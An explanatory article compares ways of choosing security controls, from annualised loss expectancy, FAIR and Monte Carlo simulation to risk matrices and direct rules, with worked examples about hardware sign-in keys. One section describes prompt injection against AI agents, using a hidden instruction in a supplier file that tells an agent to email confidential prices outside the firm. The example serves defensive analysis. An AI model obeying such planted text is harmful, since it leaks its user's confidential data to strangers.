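# Choosing security controls by quantified risk or by direct decision rules, from company networks to AI agents

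## What it means to choose a security control

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm to a computer system. Passwords, backups and network filters are controls, and so is a rule that a second person must approve large payments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security guidance for federal bodies, similarly defines security controls in its glossary as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that it is there when people need it.

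No organisation can adopt every control, because each one requires money or staff time or makes work less convenient. Security professionals disagree about how to choose. Some estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, then compare the options by the loss each would avoid. Others choose without estimating likelihood, using facts they already have, such as what a system does, how severe a flaw is and what the fix costs. The dispute began with company networks and now extends to software in which an AI model takes actions on a person's behalf.

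### The basic terms

In an invented example, a firm's staff sign in to email and internal systems with a password. An attacker who obtains a password can take over the account, read its mail and send false invoices in the employee's name. The firm must decide whether to require hardware sign-in keys, small devices that employees plug in or tap at sign-in, so that a stolen password is no longer enough to open an account. The keys would cost $60,000 a year in total.

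NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. The guide separates the threat source from the threat event. At the firm, the source is a criminal who sends staff to a fake sign-in page, and the event is the criminal's use of the stolen password. Sources need not be hostile. An attacker or a malicious administrator can take a server offline, but so can an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

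A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. The firm's vulnerability is that anyone with the password to an account can log in to it. NIST traces most vulnerabilities in information systems to controls that an organisation never applied, or applied but left with some weakness. It also counts weaknesses outside these systems, such as poor communication within an agency or dependence on a particular supplier.

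Likelihood is the chance that harm will occur within a stated period, such as the next year. In NIST's guide, assessors judge how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to do harm once started, then combine the two. They look at attackers' intent, capability and choice of targets, and can use historical records for accidents. When an event is almost certain to happen within the period, such as an account takeover at a firm that suffers several every year, its frequency may be more useful than its probability.

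Impact is the size of the harm. A takeover might leave the firm with a fraudulent payment, an investigation and some days of lost work. It might also hurt customers whose details were in the mailbox, and NIST's definition includes harm to individuals and other organisations. A firm may therefore pay for a control that protects someone else.

NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. Hardware keys would leave some, because an attacker could still infect a laptop whose owner has already signed in, or persuade the help desk to reset an account. NIST's guide calls it threat shifting when attackers respond to a control by changing their timing, target, resources or method. The benefit of the keys is therefore the harm they prevent after attackers have adapted, which may be less than the harm that stolen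 passwords cause today.

The firm could also respond without adding a control. It could stop offering remote access, buy insurance to transfer part of the loss, or leave the weakness in place and record that choice, which is called risk acceptance. Deciding about the keys always means comparing them with an alternative, even if that alternative is to do nothing.

### Two senses of "risk"

People use "risk" to mean a danger, a weakness, a person who might do harm or the chance that something goes wrong, and security professionals often use it just as loosely. Jack Jones, who created a widely used method for quantifying risk, reserves the word for loss events, such as a criminal's theft of customers' personal data, because an analyst can ask how often a loss event will happen and how much it will cost. When he shows audiences a list that includes weak passwords, disgruntled employees, reputation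 and cybercriminals, they usually call all of them risks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Risk*, Jones (2018) instead classifies weak passwords as deficient controls, disgruntled employees and cybercriminals as sources of threat, and reputation as an asset.

The technical sense combines those two quantities. NIST's guide defines risk as a measure of how much a circumstance or event threatens an entity, typically as a function of its likelihood and the harm it would cause. Some common phrases are incorrect under this definition. In *How Much Risk Does that Risk Represent?*, Jones describes correcting a student who spoke of "the risk of that impact". The student meant the probability of the impact, since risk already includes impact. The class thought the correction was pedantic, and it would be in ordinary conversation.

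Official definitions of risk also vary. NIST's glossary entry for *risk* collects more than two dozen from government documents. Most combine likelihood with impact, but one defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and another, from cryptography, concerns the probability that a forged message passes a check. The usual definition does not specify how to combine likelihood and impact. The 2012 guide leaves that to each organisation, while NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) multiplies them and calls the product "exposure".

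Much of the dispute over method depends on which sense of "risk" a speaker means. In the everyday sense, "security is about managing risk" is close to a truism, since everyone in the field wants less harm. In the technical sense, it means that people should estimate likelihood and impact, and that the estimates will help them choose. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling (the systematic search for what could go wrong with a system), rejects the technical claim. He told a security conference in November 2025 that measuring and managing risk is a waste of effort and, as SC Media reported in *OWASP Global AppSec*, explained that he meant the quantified sense, not the ordinary English one. A listener who misses the distinction will think he is advising people to ignore danger. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of agreeing that a weak password is "a risk" and concluding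 that somebody must therefore calculate its likelihood and impact.

The two men largely agree on the definition. In *Risk Management and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack defines a threat as a possible future problem and a risk as a quantified threat. They disagree about how often threats are worth quantifying.

### Two approaches and a third practice

Defenders of quantified risk point out that every firm ranks its security problems whenever it pays to fix one and postpones another. Ranking requires some measurement, they argue, so the firm should measure openly, with defined terms and stated assumptions. Executives want to know how often losses will happen and how big they will be, and a figure in dollars lets them weigh security against other uses of the money. Jones (2017), in *Evolving Cyberrisk Practices to Meet Board-level Reporting Needs*, compares two reports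 about the same faulty control. One describes "a high level of risk" and the other an annualised loss exposure of $22 million, and both propose a fix for $400,000. Only the second lets a board compare the price of the fix with the expected loss. The estimates are uncertain, so analysts express them as ranges, as in Jones's method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). At the imaginary firm, analysts would estimate how many takeovers to expect each year, what each would cost and what share the keys would stop, and then compare the avoided loss with $60,000.

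Defenders of direct decision rules reply that nobody can measure the likelihood of a rare event at a single firm, or its impact before it happens, and that a guess is a poor basis for a costly purchase. Even good numbers might not help. In *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails*, Shostack (2025) argues that it is unclear whether estimating risk does much to reduce it. He proposes that firms consider what a problem costs to address and who bears that cost, and that the field settle common questions once for everybody. If each company sets its own acceptable failure rate for phishing tests (mock fraudulent emails to staff), and the answers follow a normal curve, almost half of them will be too lax and the rest too strict. The imaginary firm would ask whether a stolen password opens anything important, whether keys block that attack, and which department has to pay for and run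 them. A published baseline, which is a fixed set of controls for every system of a given class, might already contain the answer. The firm could then require the keys without forecasting takeovers.

Many organisations do neither of these things in full. They keep a risk register, a running list of the problems they have identified, with a score and an owner for each. The template in NIST's 2025 publication has a dozen fields, and the firm's entry for account takeover might look like this:

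| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 14 |
| Priority | High |
| Description | A criminal uses a stolen password to enter a staff account and send false invoices |
| Category | Access control |
| Likelihood | Moderate |
| Impact | High |
| Exposure rating | High |
| Type of response | Mitigate |
| Cost of response | $60,000 a year |
| Description of response | Require hardware sign-in keys |
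| Owner | Head of IT |
| Status | Awaiting decision |

A register can also hold probabilities and dollar ranges. The third practice, which both camps criticise, is rating each risk in it "high", "medium" or "low" and using those labels to decide the order of work. The labels often come from a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact in which each cell has a rating.

A matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose that a likelihood of at least 10% a year counts as high, and so does an impact of at least $100,000. An event rates "high" if both are high and "medium" if only one is. A 9% chance of losing $5 million then rates medium, and an 11% chance of losing $110,000 rates high. Multiplying chance by loss gives $450,000 for the first and $12,100 for the second, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk above one about 37 times as large.

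In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Computer security fits this pattern, with many small, frequent incidents and a few very large, rare ones. Cox also found that two users can give the same quantitative risk opposite ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work to argue for replacing ranked labels with probability distributions.

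Jones's evidence against the labels comes from his own experience. He wrote in 2018 that 70% to 90% of the "high risks" he had examined in organisations over several years were not high. This is one practitioner's tally, and Jones was then an executive at RiskLens, a risk quantification company, but it fits Cox's point about subjective ratings.

A more precise number would answer Jones's objection to the register but not Shostack's. In *Zen and the art of not quantifying risk*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack writes that the work of dealing with a problem depends mostly on the change it requires, and a risk rating contains no information about that change. Labeling something "high risk" when it is hard to fix causes trouble with auditors and arguments between security staff and developers. He thinks coarse categories, such as rough "T-shirt sizes", may be enough when security staff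 meet with the people who will make the change.

Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a software engineer, defended the labels in December 2024. He wrote that sorting problems into simple categories of likelihood and impact takes minutes and gives him 90% of the value of a full quantitative exercise. The 90% is his impression rather than a measurement, but the method does save time. NIST's guide describes strengths and weaknesses in both approaches. It says categories make results easy to communicate but make ranking difficult, and that experts may disagree widely unless someone defines each level clearly. According to the guide, numbers best support comparisons of cost and benefit, but they lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden subjective judgements, and the expert time they need can outweigh what they add.

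### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent uses a language model, a program that reads and produces text, to choose and carry out actions through tools such as email, files or a web browser. An agent with access to a mailbox can send a message itself, whereas a chatbot that drafts one leaves a person to send it.

That ability makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads can turn it against its user's purpose. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's quote, and somebody has added a line to the file, in white text on a white background, with an instruction to email the quote to an outside address. The manager cannot see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text. Language models have no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. If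 the agent follows the hidden instruction, it sends confidential prices to a stranger from the manager's account.

The same terms apply here. The person who planted the line is the threat source, the agent's tendency to obey it is the vulnerability, and the leak of the prices is the impact. Hardware sign-in keys would not help, because the manager has already signed in to the account the agent is using. The firm could require the agent to get approval before emailing any new address, which would interrupt someone each time, or it could remove the agent's ability to send mail, which would make it less useful. The firm could choose between these controls by estimating how often such files will arrive and what a leak would cost, or it could adopt a flat rule that no agent that reads outside documents may send mail without a person's approval.

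## How quantified risk selects a control

Analysts use annualised loss expectancy (ALE) to compare a control's yearly cost with the loss it should prevent. ALE is the expected number of loss events a year multiplied by the expected loss per event. If a firm expects one account takeover every four years, at an average cost of $400,000, its ALE from takeovers is $100,000. A control that halves the frequency of takeovers saves $50,000 a year and is worth buying if it costs less than that.

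### Origins in US government guidance

The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) set out this calculation for managers of federal computer centres. The bureau, which later became NIST, was mainly concerned with physical threats such as fires, floods, intruders and power failures. In one example, a power failure can delay a centre's work for four different lengths of time:

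| Delay | Annual probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.75 | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| Four hours | 0.31 | $21,000 | $6,510 |
| Eight hours | 0.10 | $67,000 | $6,700 |
| One day | 0.09 | $260,000 | $23,400 |
| Total | | | $38,860 |

The one-day delay is the least likely but accounts for 60% of the total. A generator that prevented all four delays would be worth up to $38,860 a year. The bureau told agencies to adopt a protective measure only if it cost less each year than the resulting reduction in expected loss, and to choose the mix of measures with the lowest total cost.

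The bureau acknowledged that human acts were harder to forecast than power failures. To estimate fraud, it assumed that an embezzler could steal 1% of a payment run before anyone noticed, and would tamper with no more than one program change in ten. For three payment programs, this gave an expected loss of $155,000 a year. The bureau conceded that this might look improbable and suggested that further rounds of judgement could lower it to $20,000. A control costing $50,000 a year could pass the cost test at the first figure but not at the second. The bureau still thought the exercise useful because it drew attention to a program that paid out little money but that programmers changed often.

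In 1978 the Office of Management and Budget began requiring federal agencies to analyse risk. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) gave them a quicker procedure, adapted from the work of Robert Courtney at IBM. Analysts rounded each loss to a power of ten and each frequency to one of eight steps, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. With *i* as the index for loss and *f* as the index for frequency, the formula was:

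ALE = 10^(f + i − 3) / 3

A loss of $100,000 has *i* = 5, and a frequency of once in three years has *f* = 3, so the ALE is about $33,000. For most of the analysis, the bureau considered estimates accurate enough if they were within a factor of ten. It advised agencies to refine them where the choice of safeguards required it.

The 1979 guideline also dealt with controls that overlap. In its example, measure A saves $24,000 a year and measure B saves $25,000, but adding A to B costs $10,000 and saves only $6,000 more, since both work against the same threats. An analyst therefore has to judge each control by what it adds to the organisation's other controls. In February 2005, NIST withdrew the National Bureau of Standards' 1974 guidelines, but ALE remains in use.

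### FAIR's tree of factors

FAIR divides frequency and loss into smaller parts that may be easier to estimate. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, maintains one version. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method and which Jones has chaired, publishes another.

The method has commercial backing. A RiskLens employee helped write The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*. Jack Freund and Jones wrote the main textbook on FAIR, which Ben Rothke reviewed enthusiastically in *Measuring and Managing Information Risk*. His one criticism was that they should have been more open about their own firm making the FAIR software they mention.

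The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) derives loss event frequency from two factors. Threat event frequency is how often somebody acts in a way that could cause a loss, and susceptibility is the probability that such an act does cause one. Loss magnitude also has two parts. Primary loss comes directly from the event, and secondary loss comes from the reactions of other people, such as customers and regulators. The firm choosing sign-in keys might fill in the tree like this:

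| Factor | Invented estimate |
|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | 5 attempts a year to take over a staff account |
| Susceptibility | 5% of attempts succeed |
| Loss event frequency | 5 × 5% = 0.25 takeovers a year |
| Primary loss | $93,000 for investigation and lost work |
| Secondary loss | 50% chance of claims and lost customers costing $1 million, or $500,000 on average |
| Loss magnitude | $93,000 + $500,000 = $593,000 per takeover |

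Analysts can divide the factors further. Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act, given the value, effort and danger they perceive. Susceptibility depends on the attackers' capability and the strength of the controls. Analysts rate both as percentiles of the whole population of attackers, so a control at the 80th percentile should stop all but the most capable fifth. The FAIR Institute describes these ratings as abstract measurements, so they are hard to check against experience. An analyst can skip them and estimate susceptibility directly, or start from the firm's own record of takeovers.

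The FAIR Institute lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage, and loss of competitive advantage. The Open Group measures all of them from the perspective of whoever owns or is accountable for the asset. Harm to a customer therefore counts only if the customer sues, leaves or otherwise causes the firm a loss. A firm that wants to protect customers for their own sake has to count customers' losses separately.

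Hardware keys mainly reduce susceptibility, the share of attempts that succeed. If they cut it from 5% to 1%, takeovers fall from 0.25 to 0.05 a year, a reduction of 80%. The original FAIR model has no method for calculating how much the keys reduce susceptibility. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that analysts had to estimate this themselves, and presents an extension, FAIR-CAM, as the remedy.

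### Calibrated ranges

Instead of a single number such as "5 attempts", analysts usually give a range that they are 90% confident contains the true value. An analyst's estimates are calibrated if about 90% of these ranges contain the true value. Beginners tend to make their ranges too narrow, and most training to correct this consists of practice questions with known answers.

In one exercise, the estimator chooses between winning a prize if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. People who prefer the wheel are less than 90% confident in their range and should widen it, while people who prefer the range should narrow it. Jones's *The Quality of Qualitative Risk Measurements* recommends Douglas Hubbard as the source for such techniques. Hubbard is a consultant whose firm sells training in them.

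The Open Group calls a measurement accurate if the actual result lies within the estimated range. By that standard, a range from $1 to $1 trillion would nearly always be accurate, so the range must also be narrow enough to help with the decision. Practice on general questions may not make people good at forecasting cyberattacks.

Analysts also have to choose the shape of the distribution, which determines how likely each value in the range is and how far values can fall outside it. The Open Group's *O-RA Standard* used to ask for a separate confidence level in the most likely value, but now the choice of distribution determines it. The FAIR Institute lets the analyst choose the distribution. In *Attacking FAIR*, a defence of FAIR against vendors of competing products, Jones argued that additional data brings diminishing returns and that organisations exhaust themselves by seeking perfection.

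### The calculation for the sign-in keys

Suppose the firm's analysts estimate, each with 90% confidence, that takeovers happen between 0.1 and 0.5 times a year and that a takeover costs between $50,000 and $2 million. They use a lognormal distribution for both, so the logarithm of each quantity follows a normal curve. This distribution excludes negative values and allows for a few very large ones.

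On the logarithmic scale, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median. Three formulas then give the mean:

- Median = √(lower end × upper end)
- σ = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29
- Mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

| | Takeovers a year | Loss per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 0.1 to 0.5 | $50,000 to $2 million |
| Median | 0.224 | $316,000 |
| σ | 0.489 | 1.121 |
| Mean divided by median | 1.127 | 1.875 |
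| Mean | 0.252 | $593,000 |

Multiplying the unrounded means gives an ALE of about $149,000. Keys that prevent 80% of takeovers save about $120,000 a year and leave about $30,000 of expected loss. After paying $60,000 for the keys, the firm is better off by about $60,000 a year on average. Multiplying the means is correct only if frequency and loss are independent, as The Open Group assumes. If takeovers tended to cost more in years when there were more of them, the true ALE would be higher.

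The mean loss is far above the median because losses can rise much further above the median than they can fall below it. Under this distribution, a takeover that costs ten times the median is as unlikely as one that costs a tenth of it. The first costs about $2.8 million more than the median and the second only $285,000 less, so together they raise the mean. About 71% of takeovers would cost less than the mean.

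This difference can reverse the decision. An analyst who multiplied the medians would estimate a loss of about $71,000 a year. The keys would save $57,000 of that, so the analyst would reject them at $60,000. The mean is the right figure for a long-run average because the firm would have to pay for the rare, expensive takeovers as well as the typical ones.

It also makes the answer depend on losses that perhaps nobody at the firm has seen. Under these assumptions, 5% of takeovers cost more than $2 million, the top of the analysts' range, and they account for 30% of the expected loss. If the analysts cut the distribution off at $2 million, the mean loss would fall to about $437,000 and the annual saving to about $88,000. The keys would still save more than they cost, but by less than half as much.

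### Monte Carlo simulation and the loss exceedance curve

An ALE of $149,000 does not describe a typical year. Most years would have no takeover at all, and a bad year could cost millions. Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to find how likely each outcome is. For the sign-in case, the program would:

1. Draw a yearly takeover rate from the frequency distribution.
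2. Draw the number of takeovers in one simulated year at that rate.
3. Draw a loss for each takeover from the loss distribution and add them up.
4. Repeat this for perhaps 100,000 years, then count how many exceed each level of loss.

The results form a loss exceedance curve, which plots each amount against the probability of losing more than that amount in a year. With takeovers arriving independently at the drawn rate, the curves with and without keys pass through approximately these points:

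| Loss in one year | Chance of exceeding it without keys | Chance of exceeding it with keys |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 22% | 5% |
| $100,000 | 19% | 4% |
| $500,000 | 9% | 2% |
| $1 million | 4% | 0.8% |
| $2 million | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The firm could not learn from the average alone that it has a 4% chance of losing more than $1 million in a year. If such a loss would bankrupt it, the owners might pay more for the keys than the $120,000 they save on average. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100,000, but few small firms would be indifferent between them. The FAIR Institute lets analysts report the chance of exceeding a given loss instead of an annual average.

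In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend drawing a second curve that shows the highest probability management would tolerate for each loss. Wherever the loss exceedance curve lies above it, the firm needs to reduce its exposure. Executives therefore have to set a limit in advance instead of asking whether the risk is high.

### Return on security investment

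Return on security investment (ROSI) expresses the result as a percentage:

ROSI = (reduction in ALE − cost of control) / cost of control

Moore's computer science lecture notes, *Managing Security Investment* (2012), give the numerator of ROSI as the ALE without the investment, minus the ALE with it, minus its cost. The keys have a ROSI of about 99%, so each dollar spent on them returns about $1.99. The $400,000 fix in Jones's board report would cut the exposure from $22 million to $4 million, for a ROSI of 4,400%. That example is hypothetical, and few real decisions are likely to be so easy.

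A percentage can also mislead when the options differ in size. A $1,000 control that saves $5,000 has a ROSI of 400% but leaves the firm only $4,000 better off. If the firm can buy only one of the two, the keys are the better purchase, so it should compare dollar amounts instead of percentages.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The sign-in calculation concerns a single purchase at a fixed price. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend when it can choose any amount. In their model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending, and *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The expected loss without new spending is therefore *vL*. If the firm spends *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to *S(z, v)*, and the expected net benefit is:

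[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Everything then depends on how quickly *S* falls. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

- S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

For both classes of function, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The result is easiest to derive for functions of the form v^(αz + 1), which can be rewritten as v × e^(−kz), where k = −α ln v. Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives a best spend of ln(kvL) / k. Dividing by the expected loss, vL, gives the share to spend, which is ln(y) / y with y = kvL. This share reaches its maximum of 1/e when y = e.

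The limit is often well above the best amount to spend. With β = 1 in the other family, the best amount never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. If L is $400,000 and α is 0.00001, a firm certain to suffer a breach when attacked should spend $100,000. If half the attacks would succeed, it should spend about $41,000, or 21% of an expected loss of $200,000.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. With v^(αz + 1) and the same values of L and α, the firm should spend nothing when *v* is below about 0.1, because there is little to gain, or above about 0.7, because making a breach much less likely costs too much. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns this into a procedure in which a firm adds $1 million at a time and stops when the next million would save less than it costs. In its invented example, the firm spends $4 million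 to protect information worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach. The first million cuts the expected loss by $45 million, the fourth by $1.35 million, and a fifth would cut it by about $730,000. The firm spends $3 million on information of the same value with an 80% chance of a breach, because the paper assumes that spending there reduces the danger faster, so another million stops being worthwhile sooner.

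The 37% limit on spending depends on the assumptions of Gordon and Loeb's model. They assume a single threat, no fixed costs, and a firm that cares only about average outcomes. They also assume that each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and they exclude catastrophic losses. They left open whether the limit applied to every function that meets their mathematical conditions. In 2006, Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not, by constructing functions for which the best level of spending approaches 50% of expected loss. With one smoothness condition relaxed, the best level came close to 100%. Mathematicians later extended the 37% result to a wider class of functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, but it still has exceptions.

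For this firm, 37% of the ALE is about $55,000. The sign-in keys cost $60,000, yet they leave the firm better off. The limit assumes that spending can be adjusted smoothly, but the firm cannot buy slightly less of the same protection for slightly less money, at least if it wants to cover every account. Gordon and Loeb noted that fixed costs could raise the total share worth spending. For a decision about a particular product, comparing its cost directly with the loss it avoids is more useful than their limit.

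### The case against coloured matrices

Supporters of quantified risk object that a red or "high" rating leaves out the price of a control and the share of losses it prevents. Cox lists this among the limitations of risk matrices and argues that their categories cannot support allocating resources effectively. Two red risks may need very different amounts of money, and a cheap fix for a yellow risk may prevent more loss than an expensive fix for either red one.

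Jones adds that the ratings don't show how people reached them. Security professionals asked how much risk a weak password represents usually answer "high", "medium" or "low" without specifying which loss they mean or which other controls might prevent it, so two colleagues can argue over a rating while imagining different events. Jones believes that once an analyst has defined the event, chosen a model and gathered the data, putting numbers on the risk takes almost no extra effort. This is plausible for a careful analysis, but people like matrices largely because they can fill them in without doing that work.

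Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than chance, which is easiest to see on a two-by-two grid. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, so more severe events are less frequent. Values above 0.5 are high, and an event rates "medium" if one of its values is high and "low" if neither is. An event with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 therefore rates "medium", while one with 0.40 and 0.35 rates "low". Multiplying frequency by severity gives a risk of 0.065 for the "medium" event and 0.14 for the "low" one, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher. It makes the same mistake for every pair of medium and low events in this example, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly on average.

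How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that could spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and the argument requires a negative one. Even so, the matrix put the real infections in the right order where their categories differed. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented cases based on a curve fitted to the data. The categories were crude, since infections rated "low" differed in calculated risk by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Their sample was small and came from public health, so it cannot show how often security teams get the order wrong.

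Cox has criticized some numerical risk estimates in security as well as matrices. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that conventional probabilistic methods, developed for engineered systems, are generally unjustified for terrorism because terrorists gather information and compare their options before they act. Many computer criminals do the same, so a firm that replaces its matrix with a simulation still has to estimate how attackers will respond to the keys.

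## Whether likelihood and loss can be estimated

Donn Parker, a veteran researcher of computer crime, argued in a 2007 column in Communications of the ACM that reductions in security risk generally cannot be measured. He made an exception for frequent losses, such as those from virus attacks, and accepted return-on-investment calculations for them because firms know from experience what they cost. He objected to estimating the risk of rare, serious events, such as fraud, espionage or sabotage, because an analyst must predict both their frequency and their impact in a particular organisation. He wanted firms to demonstrate diligence instead. Defenders of quantified risk have replies to all six of his premises, though some replies are much stronger than others.

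### Premise 1: attackers are unknown and often irrational

Parker wrote that nobody knows who the enemies are, what skills and resources they have, what they want or when they will act. The enemies may also know of vulnerabilities that the defenders have not noticed.

Ralph Langner, who analysed the Stuxnet worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, made a similar argument about critical infrastructure in 2013. He said that risk formulas require analysts to quantify events of unknown frequency, caused by an unknown assailant with unknown motives. *Mr Langner is wrong. Risk management isn't 'bound to fail'* (2013), on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, replies that people can know something about future attacks without knowing everything. It is hard to estimate the probability that a particular attacker will use a particular method against a particular weakness, but easier to estimate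 how often attacks of some kind will hit a range of organisations over a period.

The blog's example of success, predictive policing, fits only part of the problem, because police forecast crime for high-crime districts, while the firm wants to know about one building.

### Premise 2: risks depend on one another

According to Parker, frequency and impact affect each other in unknown ways, and so do different risks. Attackers who cannot exploit one vulnerability often try another, so reducing one risk may increase a second. NIST calls this threat shifting. An analyst who credits the keys with preventing 80% of takeovers may overestimate their effect if criminals target the help desk instead.

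Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what an opponent does, so it seems suited to choosing security controls. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2024) treats the choice as a game between an analyst and an attacker. The analyst gives each control a cost, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well it protects each property of each asset, such as the confidentiality of a database. Two controls with scores *a* and *b* have a combined score of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The analyst then lists every combination within the budget, decides what the attacker is likely to want, and picks the combination with the highest total score for those targets.

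Their example is an invented finance system for the Canadian government, with a budget of 15 units of effort. Every combination has to include input validation, which rejects malformed or malicious entries. The two strongest combinations also include least privilege, which gives employees only the access they need. They differ in the third control, which is either access enforcement (limits on which functions each employee can use) or information flow enforcement (limits on where data can come from and go):

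| | With access enforcement | With information flow enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 14 | 12 |
| Database confidentiality | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| Database integrity | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| Interface confidentiality | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Interface integrity | 0.968 | 0.872 |
| Total | 3.643 | 3.647 |

If the attacker cares most about the confidentiality of the user interface and then about its integrity, the analyst should choose access enforcement. If the attacker values everything equally, information flow enforcement ranks first by 0.004.

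The method does not require the probability that an attack will succeed, which Léveillé and Jaskolka think anyone is unlikely to know accurately in practice. But the analyst still has to guess the attacker's aims, and may rank them by perceived likelihood. The attacker in this game never reacts to the controls. If the attacker could see them and attack the weakest point, the analyst should now choose access enforcement, because its lowest score is 0.875, compared with 0.872 for information flow enforcement.

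Such small differences depend heavily on the scores. Léveillé and Jaskolka report that their results were not sensitive to the scores, but the result for an attacker who wants everything equally is sensitive to them. They assign 0.90 to a "very high" level of protection, and raising that to 0.91 reverses the choice. In *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, Léveillé and Jaskolka (2026) use software to apply the method to a much larger, fictional military system. This addresses the amount of calculation, which Parker did not object to. The firm can use game theory to see that it should tighten help-desk resets when it buys the keys, but not to estimate how many criminals will call the help desk.

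### Premise 3: a small failure can cause an enormous loss

Parker thought nobody could know an attack's impact in advance, because a minor attack may do more harm than a major one. His example was Barings, a London bank that collapsed because one branch in Singapore failed to separate duties.

Statisticians describe such losses with heavy-tailed distributions. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) defines these as distributions with a heavier tail than the exponential distribution, so extreme losses are more common. In one important type, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* falls in proportion to x^(−a) when *x* is large. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail, and if *a* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The ALE then has no finite value to estimate, and the average of the recorded losses never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is large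 enough to move it.

Some researchers think cyber losses are like this. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 and found values of *a* below 1. It concludes that the loss distributions mostly have infinite means, whatever the business sector or risk category, and that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

Others have found milder tails. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports that Edwards and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution described the size of data breaches. The sign-in calculation uses the same distribution, which has a finite mean. Breach size is not the same as money lost, which may explain some of the disagreement. *SoK*, a review of empirical studies by Woods and Böhme, concludes that neither the typical nor the extreme losses from cyber harms are exceptional.

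Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied the largest events through insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to help find more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations and were linked to over 5,000 claims in total. Insurance payments do not show the full economic loss, so the researchers ranked events by number of victims, adjusted for years with fewer claims. All four known catastrophes from the period (events that cost at least $1 billion) were in the top ten.

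Henderson and colleagues found it plausible that event sizes follow a power law in which events ten times as large are five to seven times rarer. They expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in the five years of claims about once in 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that the number of victims is a reasonable proxy for the money lost.

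If they are right, the largest events also dominate the average. An event ten times as large but only five to seven times as rare adds between 1.4 and 2 times as much to the expected annual loss. The expected loss therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst treats as possible. A single firm's losses have a natural limit, since its owners can rarely lose more than the firm is worth, although customers and suppliers may bear the rest. Its expected loss is therefore finite, though still sensitive to rare events, as in the sign-in calculation. An average can still be meaningful, but Parker's point about Barings is a good reason to distrust one that comes without its assumptions about extreme losses.

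### Premise 4: loss data are scarce

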